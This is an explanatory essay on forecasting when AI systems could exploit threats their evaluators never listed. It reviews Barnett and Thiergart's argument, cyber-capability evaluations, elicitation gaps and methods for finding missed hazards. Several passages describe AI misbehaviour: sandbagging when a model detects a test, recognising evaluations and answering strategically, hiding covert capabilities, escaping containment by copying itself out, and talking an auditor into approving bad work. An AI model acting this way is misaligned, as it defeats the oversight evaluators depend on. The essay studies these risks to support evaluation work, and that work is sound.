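# Predicting when AI systems will be able to exploit threats their evaluators missed

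## What the claim says and how dangerous capabilities are tested

AI developers and government institutes test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking, manipulating people or helping someone design a biological weapon. The people who run these tests, the evaluators, cannot check everything a model might do, so they start from a list of ways it could cause harm and write tests for those. They don't test for dangers missing from the list. The test results help developers decide whether to release the model and whether to train a more powerful one.

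*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) claims that methods "do not exist to predict if or when" a model will become able to use a threat that its evaluators overlooked. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart published the paper in November at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The claim appears in a longer list of assumptions behind safety testing. The paper argues that regulators should halt development where developers cannot justify those assumptions.

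They cite no experiment for this claim, and it is hard to see what experiment they could cite, since the claim is that no working method exists. A single working method would refute it, and somebody may have found one since late 2024, when the claim was made. A month later, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) went further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that the limits of evaluation are fundamental and that more thorough testing will not remove them as long as evaluators judge a model by its observed behaviour. Their argument leaves open whether methods that examine a model's internals could do better.

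### Testing a model that already exists

Barnett and Thiergart boil down the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to two procedures, one for existing models and one for future models. Breaking into a company's computer network is a useful example to follow through both, because evaluators have actually built tests for it. For an existing model the steps are:

1. **List the threat vectors.** A threat vector is a route by which an AI system, or a person using it, could cause serious harm. Here, an attacker gains a foothold on one machine, moves from there to others and ends up in control of the whole network.
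2. **Design proxy tasks.** A proxy task is a safe test whose result stands in for the dangerous act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes: a simulated company network named "The Last Ones". A full takeover takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.
3. **Elicit.** Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or further training.
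4. **Act on the result.** If the model can do the proxy tasks, the developer holds back the release, or stops training until it has dealt with the risk.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to take over the simulated network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A success like this sets a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It drew no stronger conclusion because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

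Evaluators learn much less from a failure. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, on a test called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several tries. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind the simulated network, compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that performance also rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use during the attack. Each time that computing power grew by the same factor, the model got roughly the same amount further, and the researchers saw no plateau.

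The procedure therefore relies heavily on inference from failure. If evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy task, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous capability, meaning the ability to carry out a threat vector or substantially help with it. That conclusion follows only if they elicited the model's capabilities well and a model must be able to do the proxy task before it can do the real thing. For an unlisted threat, one that the evaluators did not consider when they designed their tests, they have no failure from which to draw a conclusion.

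### Testing for a model that does not exist yet

Developers accept that merely creating some models may be dangerous. Somebody could steal a badly secured model, and a capable enough one might escape containment. Testing a finished model is too late to prevent these risks, so developers use the second procedure to try to predict the danger before the model is finished.

Evaluators first list the threat vectors of future models, such as an attack on a well-defended network. They then choose precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one and so give warning of it. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model can probably do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The evaluators design proxy tasks for the precursors and try to get current models to do them. If a model succeeds, the developer stops development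 or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place.

All of this depends on a gap between the warning and the danger, which some developers call a safety buffer. Developers can measure the buffer in time or in scale. Scale is usually measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If the buffer is smaller than the interval between rounds of tests, a model can become dangerous before the developer sees the warning.

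The number of steps a model completes in the simulated network looks like a reasonable precursor measure. Opus 4.6 got halfway, which gave some reason to expect that a later model would finish. Progress was less gradual in a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models named in its title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised this network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful models used attack paths that the evaluators had not intentionally placed.

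The institute had listed network attacks for years, so this is not quite an unlisted threat. The test could register an unplanned path because it counted any compromise of the network as success. If nobody had listed the threat, there would have been no simulation of it.

### Misuse and autonomy

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to cause harm, such as a criminal using one to attack a bank's servers. Autonomy risk is the risk that a model causes harm by acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, for example by defeating its developer's security and copying itself to an outside server.

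Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might one day be able to list every threat vector for misuse, because they only need to find those that a malicious person could find. Evaluators can also have advantages over that person, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if somebody steals the model, and a hostile state may match the evaluators' skill anyway. Even for misuse, Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can justify claiming today that such a list is complete for future models, because threat modelling, the work of drawing up the list, is too immature.

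Barnett and Thiergart consider the claim infeasible to justify for autonomy risk, because a model may identify threats that humans do not. They imagine a language model that was also trained on genomic data and identifies a biological threat that human experts have missed. In the network example, the equivalent would be a new type of software vulnerability. Evaluators could not train a model to show how well it can exploit one, because they would have no examples to train it on. The model might also do badly on purpose if it detected the test.

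The two risks also differ in when evaluators need to detect them. If evaluators discover after training that criminals could misuse a model, the developer can still decide not to release it. But if the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous. A forecast therefore matters most for autonomy risk, which is also where Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators cannot complete the list of threats.

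The distinction between the two is less clear than this suggests. A criminal can ask a strong model for ideas, and the "human" standard then includes whatever the model can come up with. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this, because their hope about misuse depends on future models having no unexpected capabilities that malicious people could learn about and use.

### Which threat, and when

The claim combines two unknowns, which threats are missing from the list and when a model will be able to exploit them. An evaluator can know one without the other. For example, AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, so it knew which threat to watch but was uncertain when models would be able to carry it out. An evaluator could also have a complete list of threats without knowing when models will be able to exploit any of them.

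Evaluators can forecast when AI systems will be able to exploit a listed threat by plotting successive models' scores on a proxy task and extending the line. They can't do this for an unlisted threat, because it has no proxy task and therefore no scores. Any forecast for an unlisted threat has to be based on something more general.

It may still be possible to predict when AI systems will be able to exploit threats their evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart allow that a developer could close the gap either by mapping all the possible future threat vectors or by giving a robust argument that the next model will be unable to exploit any that are missing. The second way does not require anyone to name the missing threat. Such an argument could use the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.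 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems of 2019 that could only complete software tasks of a few seconds. Nobody needed a full list of cyber threats to be confident that those systems could not run a 20-hour network attack. By 2025 the horizon for well-specified software tasks had reached about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate. As the horizon grows, it gets harder to argue that a model is too weak to exploit a missing threat, and this argument was never much use against threats that take only one clever step.

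### What would count as a reliable forecast

Many capabilities look predictable in hindsight, so a reliable forecast must be made before the capability appears. It must also be specific enough to be proven wrong later.

It also needs a known lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event. A correct warning is of little use if it comes a day before models can shut down hospital networks, because nobody can prepare a defence in a day. The evaluation should also count both misses, which are capabilities that arrive without a warning, and false alarms, which are warnings of capabilities that then do not appear. Both counts are needed because a forecaster can avoid every miss by warning about everything, or every false alarm by staying silent. Finally, the forecaster's probabilities should be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. For example, about one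 in five of the events rated at 20% should occur.

Suppose someone had forecast in April 2026, after the first takeover of the simulated network, a 70% chance that a model would compromise a hardened one by the end of the year. The forecast would have come true with a lead time of nearly eight months. But it would have concerned a listed threat, and a single forecast would provide almost no evidence of calibration. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that evaluators had no track record of such forecasts, and doubted there would be enough generations of models to build one before the models became dangerous.

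A forecast about threats missing from the evaluators' list can be correct but too vague to be useful. "Something unforeseen will become possible next year" is nearly certain to come true, but it doesn't help anyone prepare. A useful forecast has to narrow down the kind of threat or the date, or at least include an estimate of how capable a model can become before the list is no longer adequate.

### Where official opinion stands

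Bengio and colleagues write in their February 2026 report that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge". The report covers evidence from before December 2025 and was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

The inputs to AI progress have grown fairly steadily. Computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and one estimate puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at two- to sixfold. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. The time horizon on software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months. Individual abilities may not improve as smoothly. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Because that jump came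 from a change in the prompt, it probably reflects better elicitation as much as growth in ability.

Researchers call such jumps emergence. In the neutral sense, an emergent ability is one that smaller or earlier models did not measurably have. Bengio and colleagues use a stronger definition, under which emergent capabilities arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. This definition assumes an answer to the question of whether such capabilities can be predicted. In their main text, they write more carefully that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

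Forecasters also disagree about the overall pace of AI progress. In one pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, gave 8%.

This official position is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's claim. It is mostly about when capabilities that people can already name will arrive, and it allows that a method may yet be found. Bengio and colleagues address threats that nobody has named when they warn that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, and that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will hold against "unknown unknowns".

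A United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), said in July that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. It noted that several AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Those experts got the date wrong even though they had named the ability in advance and a public exam measures it every year.

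## The argument that warning signs cannot be relied on

Barnett and Thiergart say that a developer who uses tests of current models to forecast the capabilities of future ones relies on at least seven assumptions. They reject the first for autonomy risk because of their claim about overlooked threats. The table lists all seven and whether they think a developer could justify each one.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
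|---|---|
| 1. The list covers every threat vector that matters for the next models. | Possibly for misuse, but not yet. Infeasible for autonomy. |
| 2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities. | Possibly for misuse, if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do. Unclear how for autonomy. |
| 3. A model must gain the precursor capability before the dangerous one. | Not rigorously at present, though some orderings are likely. |
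| 4. Evaluators elicit the precursor capabilities adequately. | Possibly for misuse, if evaluators have better access to the model than attackers. Unclear how for autonomy. |
| 5. The gap in compute between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to catch. | No. Nobody can predict the size of the gap, or whether there is one. |
| 6. Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable. | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly. |
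| 7. Evaluators can make accurate forecasts from all this. | Not yet, because they have no track record. |

They are most hopeful about tracking inputs. Developers know how much compute, what data and which algorithms go into a model, and a regulator could require them to report this. But even with a complete record of inputs, forecasting what a model will be able to do requires knowing how inputs turn into abilities, and a new algorithm can change that relationship.

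The assumptions about precursors, proxy tasks, elicitation and the compute gap all concern dangers that somebody has already thought of. Only the last two assumptions could help with an unlisted threat, because a forecast of general ability does not depend on a list of threats.

### How the doubts add up

The forecast is fully justified only if all seven assumptions hold. If a developer is 90% confident in each, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Both the 90% and the independence are only illustrative. Barnett and Thiergart give no probabilities, and some of the assumptions would probably fail together. For example, evaluators who are bad at elicitation will miss precursors and also overestimate how far away the danger is.

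Unless the seven claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 90% if they all fail in the same cases, and 30% if no two ever fail in the same case, because the seven doubts of 10% then add up to 70%. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to argue that a system is safe, describes both multiplying confidences, which requires independent claims, and adding up doubts, which is sound but often highly conservative.

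In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part concerns novel cyberattacks, which evaluators cannot test for in advance because nobody knows what they will look like. The safety case therefore relies on monitoring after release. Someone must detect any new kind of attack within a day, update the safety case within five more days, and take the model offline within one more day. This argument also has seven components, and the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole. Barrett and colleagues thought that would be extremely difficult. Monitoring after release would also come too late for a model that is already dangerous during training.

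The arithmetic can mislead, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that every extra claim lowers the overall probability, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. The 48% also would not be the probability that the model is safe, because a precursor may appear first and warn the developer even if the assumption that it is strictly necessary was false.

### Warnings that come in time, too late or never

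In their December 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways that testing for precursors could turn out. In the first, which is the intended one, the precursor appears well before the danger, a test catches it, and the developer has time to prepare. In the second, the precursor appears first, but the tests are too far apart and the danger arrives before the next one. In the third, the danger arrives with no earlier sign.

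Suppose a developer tests its models at 8 and then at 32 units of effective compute. The precursor appears at 10 units and the dangerous capability at 30. The first test finds nothing because the model has neither ability yet. By the second test it has both, so the developer gets its first warning after the dangerous capability has appeared.

The gap between the precursor and the danger can fall between two tests here because the danger takes three times as much compute as the precursor, while the tests are a factor of four apart. If the developer tested at every doubling, at least one test would always land in a threefold gap, in this case the one at 16 units. Even with fourfold spacing, a test would fall inside the gap about 79% of the time (log 3 divided by log 4) if the gap is equally likely to start anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale. But a developer who does not know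 the size of the gap cannot work out how often to test.

Developers would also cross a threefold gap quickly, in about four to six months at the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues give for effective compute. In that time they would have to run the test, agree on what the result meant and put precautions in place. Poor elicitation shortens the gap further. If the evaluators' tools reveal the precursor only at 20 units, though the model has had it since 10, the extra test at 16 finds nothing and the developer is no better off than without it.

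More frequent testing does not help if the danger arrives without any earlier sign. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen if the precursor and the danger have a common cause. For example, one improvement in long-range planning might allow a model to complete both a practice attack and a real one. A better elicitation method could also raise both abilities at once, even in a model that the developer had already finished and tested.

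Evaluators are effectively always in this last position with an unlisted threat. The ability might grow slowly over many models, with plenty of early signs, but nobody is looking for them.

The scenarios also assume that everyone can tell when a warning has come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that this can be unclear. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was unclear even though the danger was listed with a threshold and METR had seen extensive non-public data.

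### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are good at establishing lower bounds on what a model can do, but evaluators still need to check what the model did. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, found that some of the harder problems in CyberSecEval 2 had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

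When a model fails a test, evaluators cannot conclude that it lacks the ability, because they cannot tell whether the test drew out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from instructions and examples it finds while working.

Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, which Glazunov and Brand show came from changes to how the model was tested. The original test gave the model an entire program and required it to reply with a single string that would exploit the bug, without writing out any reasoning. When Glazunov and Brand repeated this test, the model scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with 20, all from partial credit. They then gave it a code browser, a debugger and Python, and let it reason over up to 16 steps. It reached a perfect score within ten attempts.

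The Meta researchers who made the benchmark had concluded from the low scores that language models were far from doing well on it. Within months this proved wrong, even for a model that already existed. Their broader conclusion, that such models were unlikely to disrupt hacking yet, was more reasonable. Glazunov and Brand also thought the models needed substantial progress before they would matter much to working security researchers.

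Barnett and Thiergart thought, very tentatively, that later models might be easier to elicit, because developers would train them to work as agents. A recent measurement shows that the gap can still be large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model could use on each hacking task. At an 80% success rate, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. Models also seemed to be improving faster with the larger budget, as the trend for those released over the preceding year was about 60% steeper.

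How much elicitation matters depends on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more inference compute than evaluators typically use. This added about 12 percentage points on average to scores in advanced mathematics, and about as much on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but only 0.3 points on a medical test called HealthBench. The models could produce better medical answers than this small gain suggested. Their medical performance rose by 14 points when the researchers let them submit repeatedly and counted their best answer rather than their first, although a user without the answer key might not know which answer to pick.

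Evaluators can close some of this gap by letting models use more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a skilled person: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. For hacking and software tasks, evaluators can use this to estimate in advance how many tokens to allow. They can't do this for a threat they haven't listed, because they have no task to base the estimate on.

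Some tests are also now too easy to reveal a limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. AISI had the same problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking tests. Models may also hold back on purpose. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that the most advanced models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

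### Routes that no human would think of

The problems above could all affect a threat that evaluators know about. Barnett and Thiergart make a further argument, which applies especially to autonomy risk. Evaluators decide which abilities a dangerous task requires by considering how people would do it. A hacker who cannot exploit a simple bug probably cannot break into a bank, but this inference may not hold for a model. Models learn differently from people and from much more varied data, and may have combinations of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model could therefore carry out the dangerous task in a way that people would not, without needing to be able to do the proxy task.

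In that case better elicitation would not help, because the model really would be unable to do the proxy task but would still be dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to get worse. If a model can learn new skills by itself, it no longer has a fixed set of abilities for evaluators to test. And if AI systems do most AI research, people may not understand the work well enough to know what to test for.

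The examples given to support the argument are hypothetical. The OpenAI models that compromised AISI's hardened network did use paths that the evaluators had not planned, but a skilled human might have found those too. The argument shows that there could be paths a skilled human would not find, but not how common they are or how capable a model would have to be to use one, which leaves room for several replies.

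### Abilities that come first

Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities come before others, and give the example of basic programming coming before the ability to insert hidden back doors. The order is close to certain when the harder task contains the easier one, because a model that cannot write a working program cannot write one with a back door in it.

There is also some evidence that models gain abilities in order of difficulty. McFadyen and colleagues found that the tasks newer models were the first to solve tended to be harder. This follows partly from their method, which rated a task's difficulty by how often the models in the study solved it, so a task that only the newest models can solve counts as hard. The time a person needs to complete a task is a more independent measure of difficulty. AISI's token counts suggest that tasks that take people longer do demand more of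 a model, although with significant variation around the trend.

Newer models generally do better than their predecessors, but AISI found that they do worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. This makes it harder to predict when a model could exploit a threat that evaluators missed, because the threat may depend on a single unusual ability that does not improve in line with the average.

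Evaluators can also be sure that models will be able to write simple programs before they can write back doors, and still have no idea whether the gap is three years or one training run. They can work out which abilities a dangerous task requires only if they have thought of the task. The reply therefore works against the third assumption for some listed threats, but it leaves the compute gap unknown and does little for unlisted threats.

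### Abilities that many routes share

A better reply is that evaluators do not need a separate precursor for each threat, because most ways for an AI system to do very large harm by itself would require the same few abilities. The system would have to plan over a long period, recover from setbacks, get money or computers, and keep people from noticing. Evaluators can test for these abilities without knowing how a system would use them to do harm. For example, a model that cannot stick to a plan for a day could not carry out a month-long plan, including one the evaluators failed to list.

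Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this argument. Its case that misalignment risk is low starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". A model without such capabilities would struggle with the many harmful plans that have to stay hidden from Anthropic's staff, including plans nobody has described. But Anthropic does not treat this as a replacement for the list, since it argues separately that its threat modelling is sufficient. It also acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

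The reply works best for long plans that a model carries out alone and that people would try to stop. It is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal can supply whatever the model lacks. Someone already good at planning and hiding might need help with only one step, such as designing a toxin. Some harmful plans that a model carries out alone could also take few steps. For example, a model that discovered a flaw in widely used encryption could do a lot of damage just by posting it online.

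Evaluators would also have to decide which abilities are shared by looking at the routes they can think of, so they could still miss something. This problem is milder than the original one, because it is easier to believe that every large plan requires planning than that nobody has missed a threat vector. A harder problem is that the reply only works if evaluators can show that a model lacks the shared abilities, which requires an upper bound on those abilities. Such a bound is especially hard to establish for covert abilities, because a model that is good at hiding things might also hide that skill.

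### How far general weakness protects

A weak enough model cannot do much with any threat, whether or not its evaluators listed it. Glazunov and Brand provide some support for this. With the same tools and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow problems, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. They concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit fully from complicated tools.

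The same experiment shows how easily evaluators can underestimate a weak model. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, scored 0.26 with the tools. Its score rose to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly.

In practice, evaluators do rely on models' general weakness. METR's hardest tasks failed to give an upper bound for Mythos 5, but the results fitted a roughly on-trend improvement over earlier models. Based on this and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) also thought that a later model, Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment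 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than good safeguards or alignment training.

These judgements seem reasonable, but a forecast based on them can only give a date before which models will not be able to exploit complicated unlisted threats, not the date on which any particular threat becomes usable. The forecast is also only as accurate as the measurement of general ability it relies on.

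AISI's figures give a sense of how large the error could be. A 14-hour time horizon is about 2.8 doublings above a 2-hour one. AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the difference represents about 13 months of progress. A developer that tested only at the smaller budget could think models were a year away from completing 14-hour hacking tasks when they could already do so.

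## Searching for unlisted threats and estimating what the search missed

Evaluators can search for threats they overlooked and add them to the list, rather than just hoping that a model is too weak to exploit them. It helps to estimate roughly how much the search missed, and statisticians have methods for this.

### Hazard analysis borrowed from engineering

AI developers mostly draw up their lists by asking experts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and car making. It looks for ways a system can become unsafe even when every part works as designed. An analyst goes through four steps:

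1. Name the losses that must not happen, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a map of who or what controls what, including people, teams and computer programs, with the commands they give and the feedback they get.
3. Go through every command on the map and ask whether it could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
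4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

Mylius tried STPA on an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The example starts with 18 hazards and develops one of them into four detailed scenarios. In one scenario, the safety team notices a leak but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure. In another, the agent talks a human auditor into approving bad work. An earlier safety case for the same setting had left factors like these implicit. But that safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so improving on it is weak evidence that STPA finds what a competent team would miss.

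Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerned service failures, and nobody measured what the engineers missed. Mylius proposes that an AI company run its own pilot and compare the results with its existing list of threats. The company could then count the threats that only STPA found, but not those that both methods missed.

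STPA is useful for unlisted threats because it starts from the harm. Analysts can write down a loss such as "Somebody outside the company obtains our code" without knowing how it might happen, then work backwards to the possible routes. But they only ask questions about commands on the map, and the 18 hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed somebody had already made. If an AI system found a biological threat that no expert had thought of, as Barnett and Thiergart imagine, the map would probably contain nothing that led the analysts to it.

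### What expert searches miss

Developers can also give outside experts access to a model and ask them to look for anything worrying, without a fixed script. A virologist and a bank fraud investigator will try different things, so a varied group should cover more than the developer's own staff. It is hard to know how much more, because nobody has a complete list of threats to compare their findings with.

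Software security gives a better idea of what experts miss, since people keep finding bugs in code that others have already searched. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an AI analyser, built by the security firm AISLE, that found previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, curl and other widely used programs, even though people had reviewed the code for years and run automated tests and commercial analysis tools on it.

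Different searchers also seem to find different bugs. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed vulnerabilities each year. It is unclear whether searching eventually uses up the supply of bugs. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that the supply declined in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits.

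Evaluators can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many threats both missed, a method ecologists call capture–recapture. Suppose one team lists 40 threats, another lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 threats are also 60% of all threats, the total is 50. The two teams have listed 46 between them, so about four are missing.

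This only works if the teams search independently. Suppose there are really 100 threats, 50 that people in the field think of fairly easily and 50 that neither team would think of. The teams could produce the same lists as before. The estimate would still be 50, and nothing in the lists would show that it left out the other 50. Researchers have begun using the method on AI systems anyway. For example, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to gaps in the records of AI agents and sets out six conditions for using it. All of the paper's data is synthetic.

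A more direct approach is to hide a known number of items and count how many the searchers find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models this way, using software flaws. When a C file contained one flaw, Qwen2.5-72B found it 91% of the time. When a file contained nine, it found only 39% of them on average, and it found all nine in about 5% of files. Models tended to report a few flaws and stop. Newer models would probably do better, but the method is valuable because it measures how much a search misses. Evaluators could adapt it by withholding a known threat from the people who draw up the list and checking whether they identify it.

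Missing a threat also makes the total risk look smaller. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) measured this for algorithms that estimate how likely an engineered system is to fail. The median estimate was 99% of the true probability when an algorithm had learned all the ways the test system could fail. It fell to 67% when the algorithm had not learned all of them properly, and the worst estimate in that group was 6%. The researchers could calculate this only because they had chosen systems whose failure modes they already knew.

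### Models that explore other models

Searching by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried having AI models do it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist is given a random selection of earlier tasks and writes code for a new family of tasks, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It then compares the new family with the most similar earlier tasks and discards the family if it is not "interestingly new". Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure mode if it consistently fails.

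With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about $0.10. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed people, who considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with people's judgements, but they were slightly too generous and less reliable on very hard tasks. This unreliability matters for safety because dangerous new abilities are likely to show up on hard tasks. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlighted is also doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views and answered that it was a square pyramid. Taken literally, the description gives a front view 7 units tall and a side view 5 units tall, so no solid fits it.

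Lu and colleagues did not measure what the search missed, but two of their results suggest that it missed a lot. First, about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run, so the search was not close to running out of new tasks. Second, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the model being explored, it came up with 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including many unusual and interdisciplinary ones that GPT-4o had not proposed. Part of the difference could come from the filter, because each scientist decided for itself what counted as new. Still, they reasonably recommend using several scientists.

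Later projects extend the idea. The scientist in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also builds an archive of tasks, with instructions to look for surprising capabilities or failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) splits its search between new areas and areas where a model has already made mistakes, then groups the mistakes into recurring types. Finding mistakes helps make models more reliable, but evaluators looking for unlisted threats mostly need to find what a model does unexpectedly well.

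None of these systems lists threats directly. If one showed that a model was very good at reading fragments of genetic code, somebody would still have to work out how a criminal could use that ability. Lu and colleagues used only text tasks answered in a single reply, so their search could not have found an ability that takes hours of work with tools.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose testers report 200 independent examples of a model doing something dangerous, and evaluators sort them into kinds. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next example will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

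We can see why it works by putting the 200 findings in random order and looking at the last one. It is of a new kind only if no other finding is of that kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. So the last finding had a 12/200 chance of being new. The next finding should be very slightly less likely to be new, because there is one more finding to compare it with.

The estimate therefore tends to be a little too high, which is the safer direction. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, checked this by simulating a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 bug reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, while the true chance that the next report would show a new bug averaged 7.7%. However, the estimate was an upper bound only on average, and it was below the true value in 43% of the simulations with 50 reports.

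The estimate can also be quite inaccurate for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of kinds, as long as the findings are independent. With N findings, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 findings, the margin at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points, so the evaluators who estimated 6% could only conclude at that confidence level that the true figure was below 42%. With 20,000 findings, the margin would be 3.6 points. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case.

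*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives a simpler calculation for when testers stop finding anything new. After T independent cases with nothing new, the chance that the next case is new is at most ln(1/δ)/T, with confidence 1 − δ. For 200 cases and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.5%.

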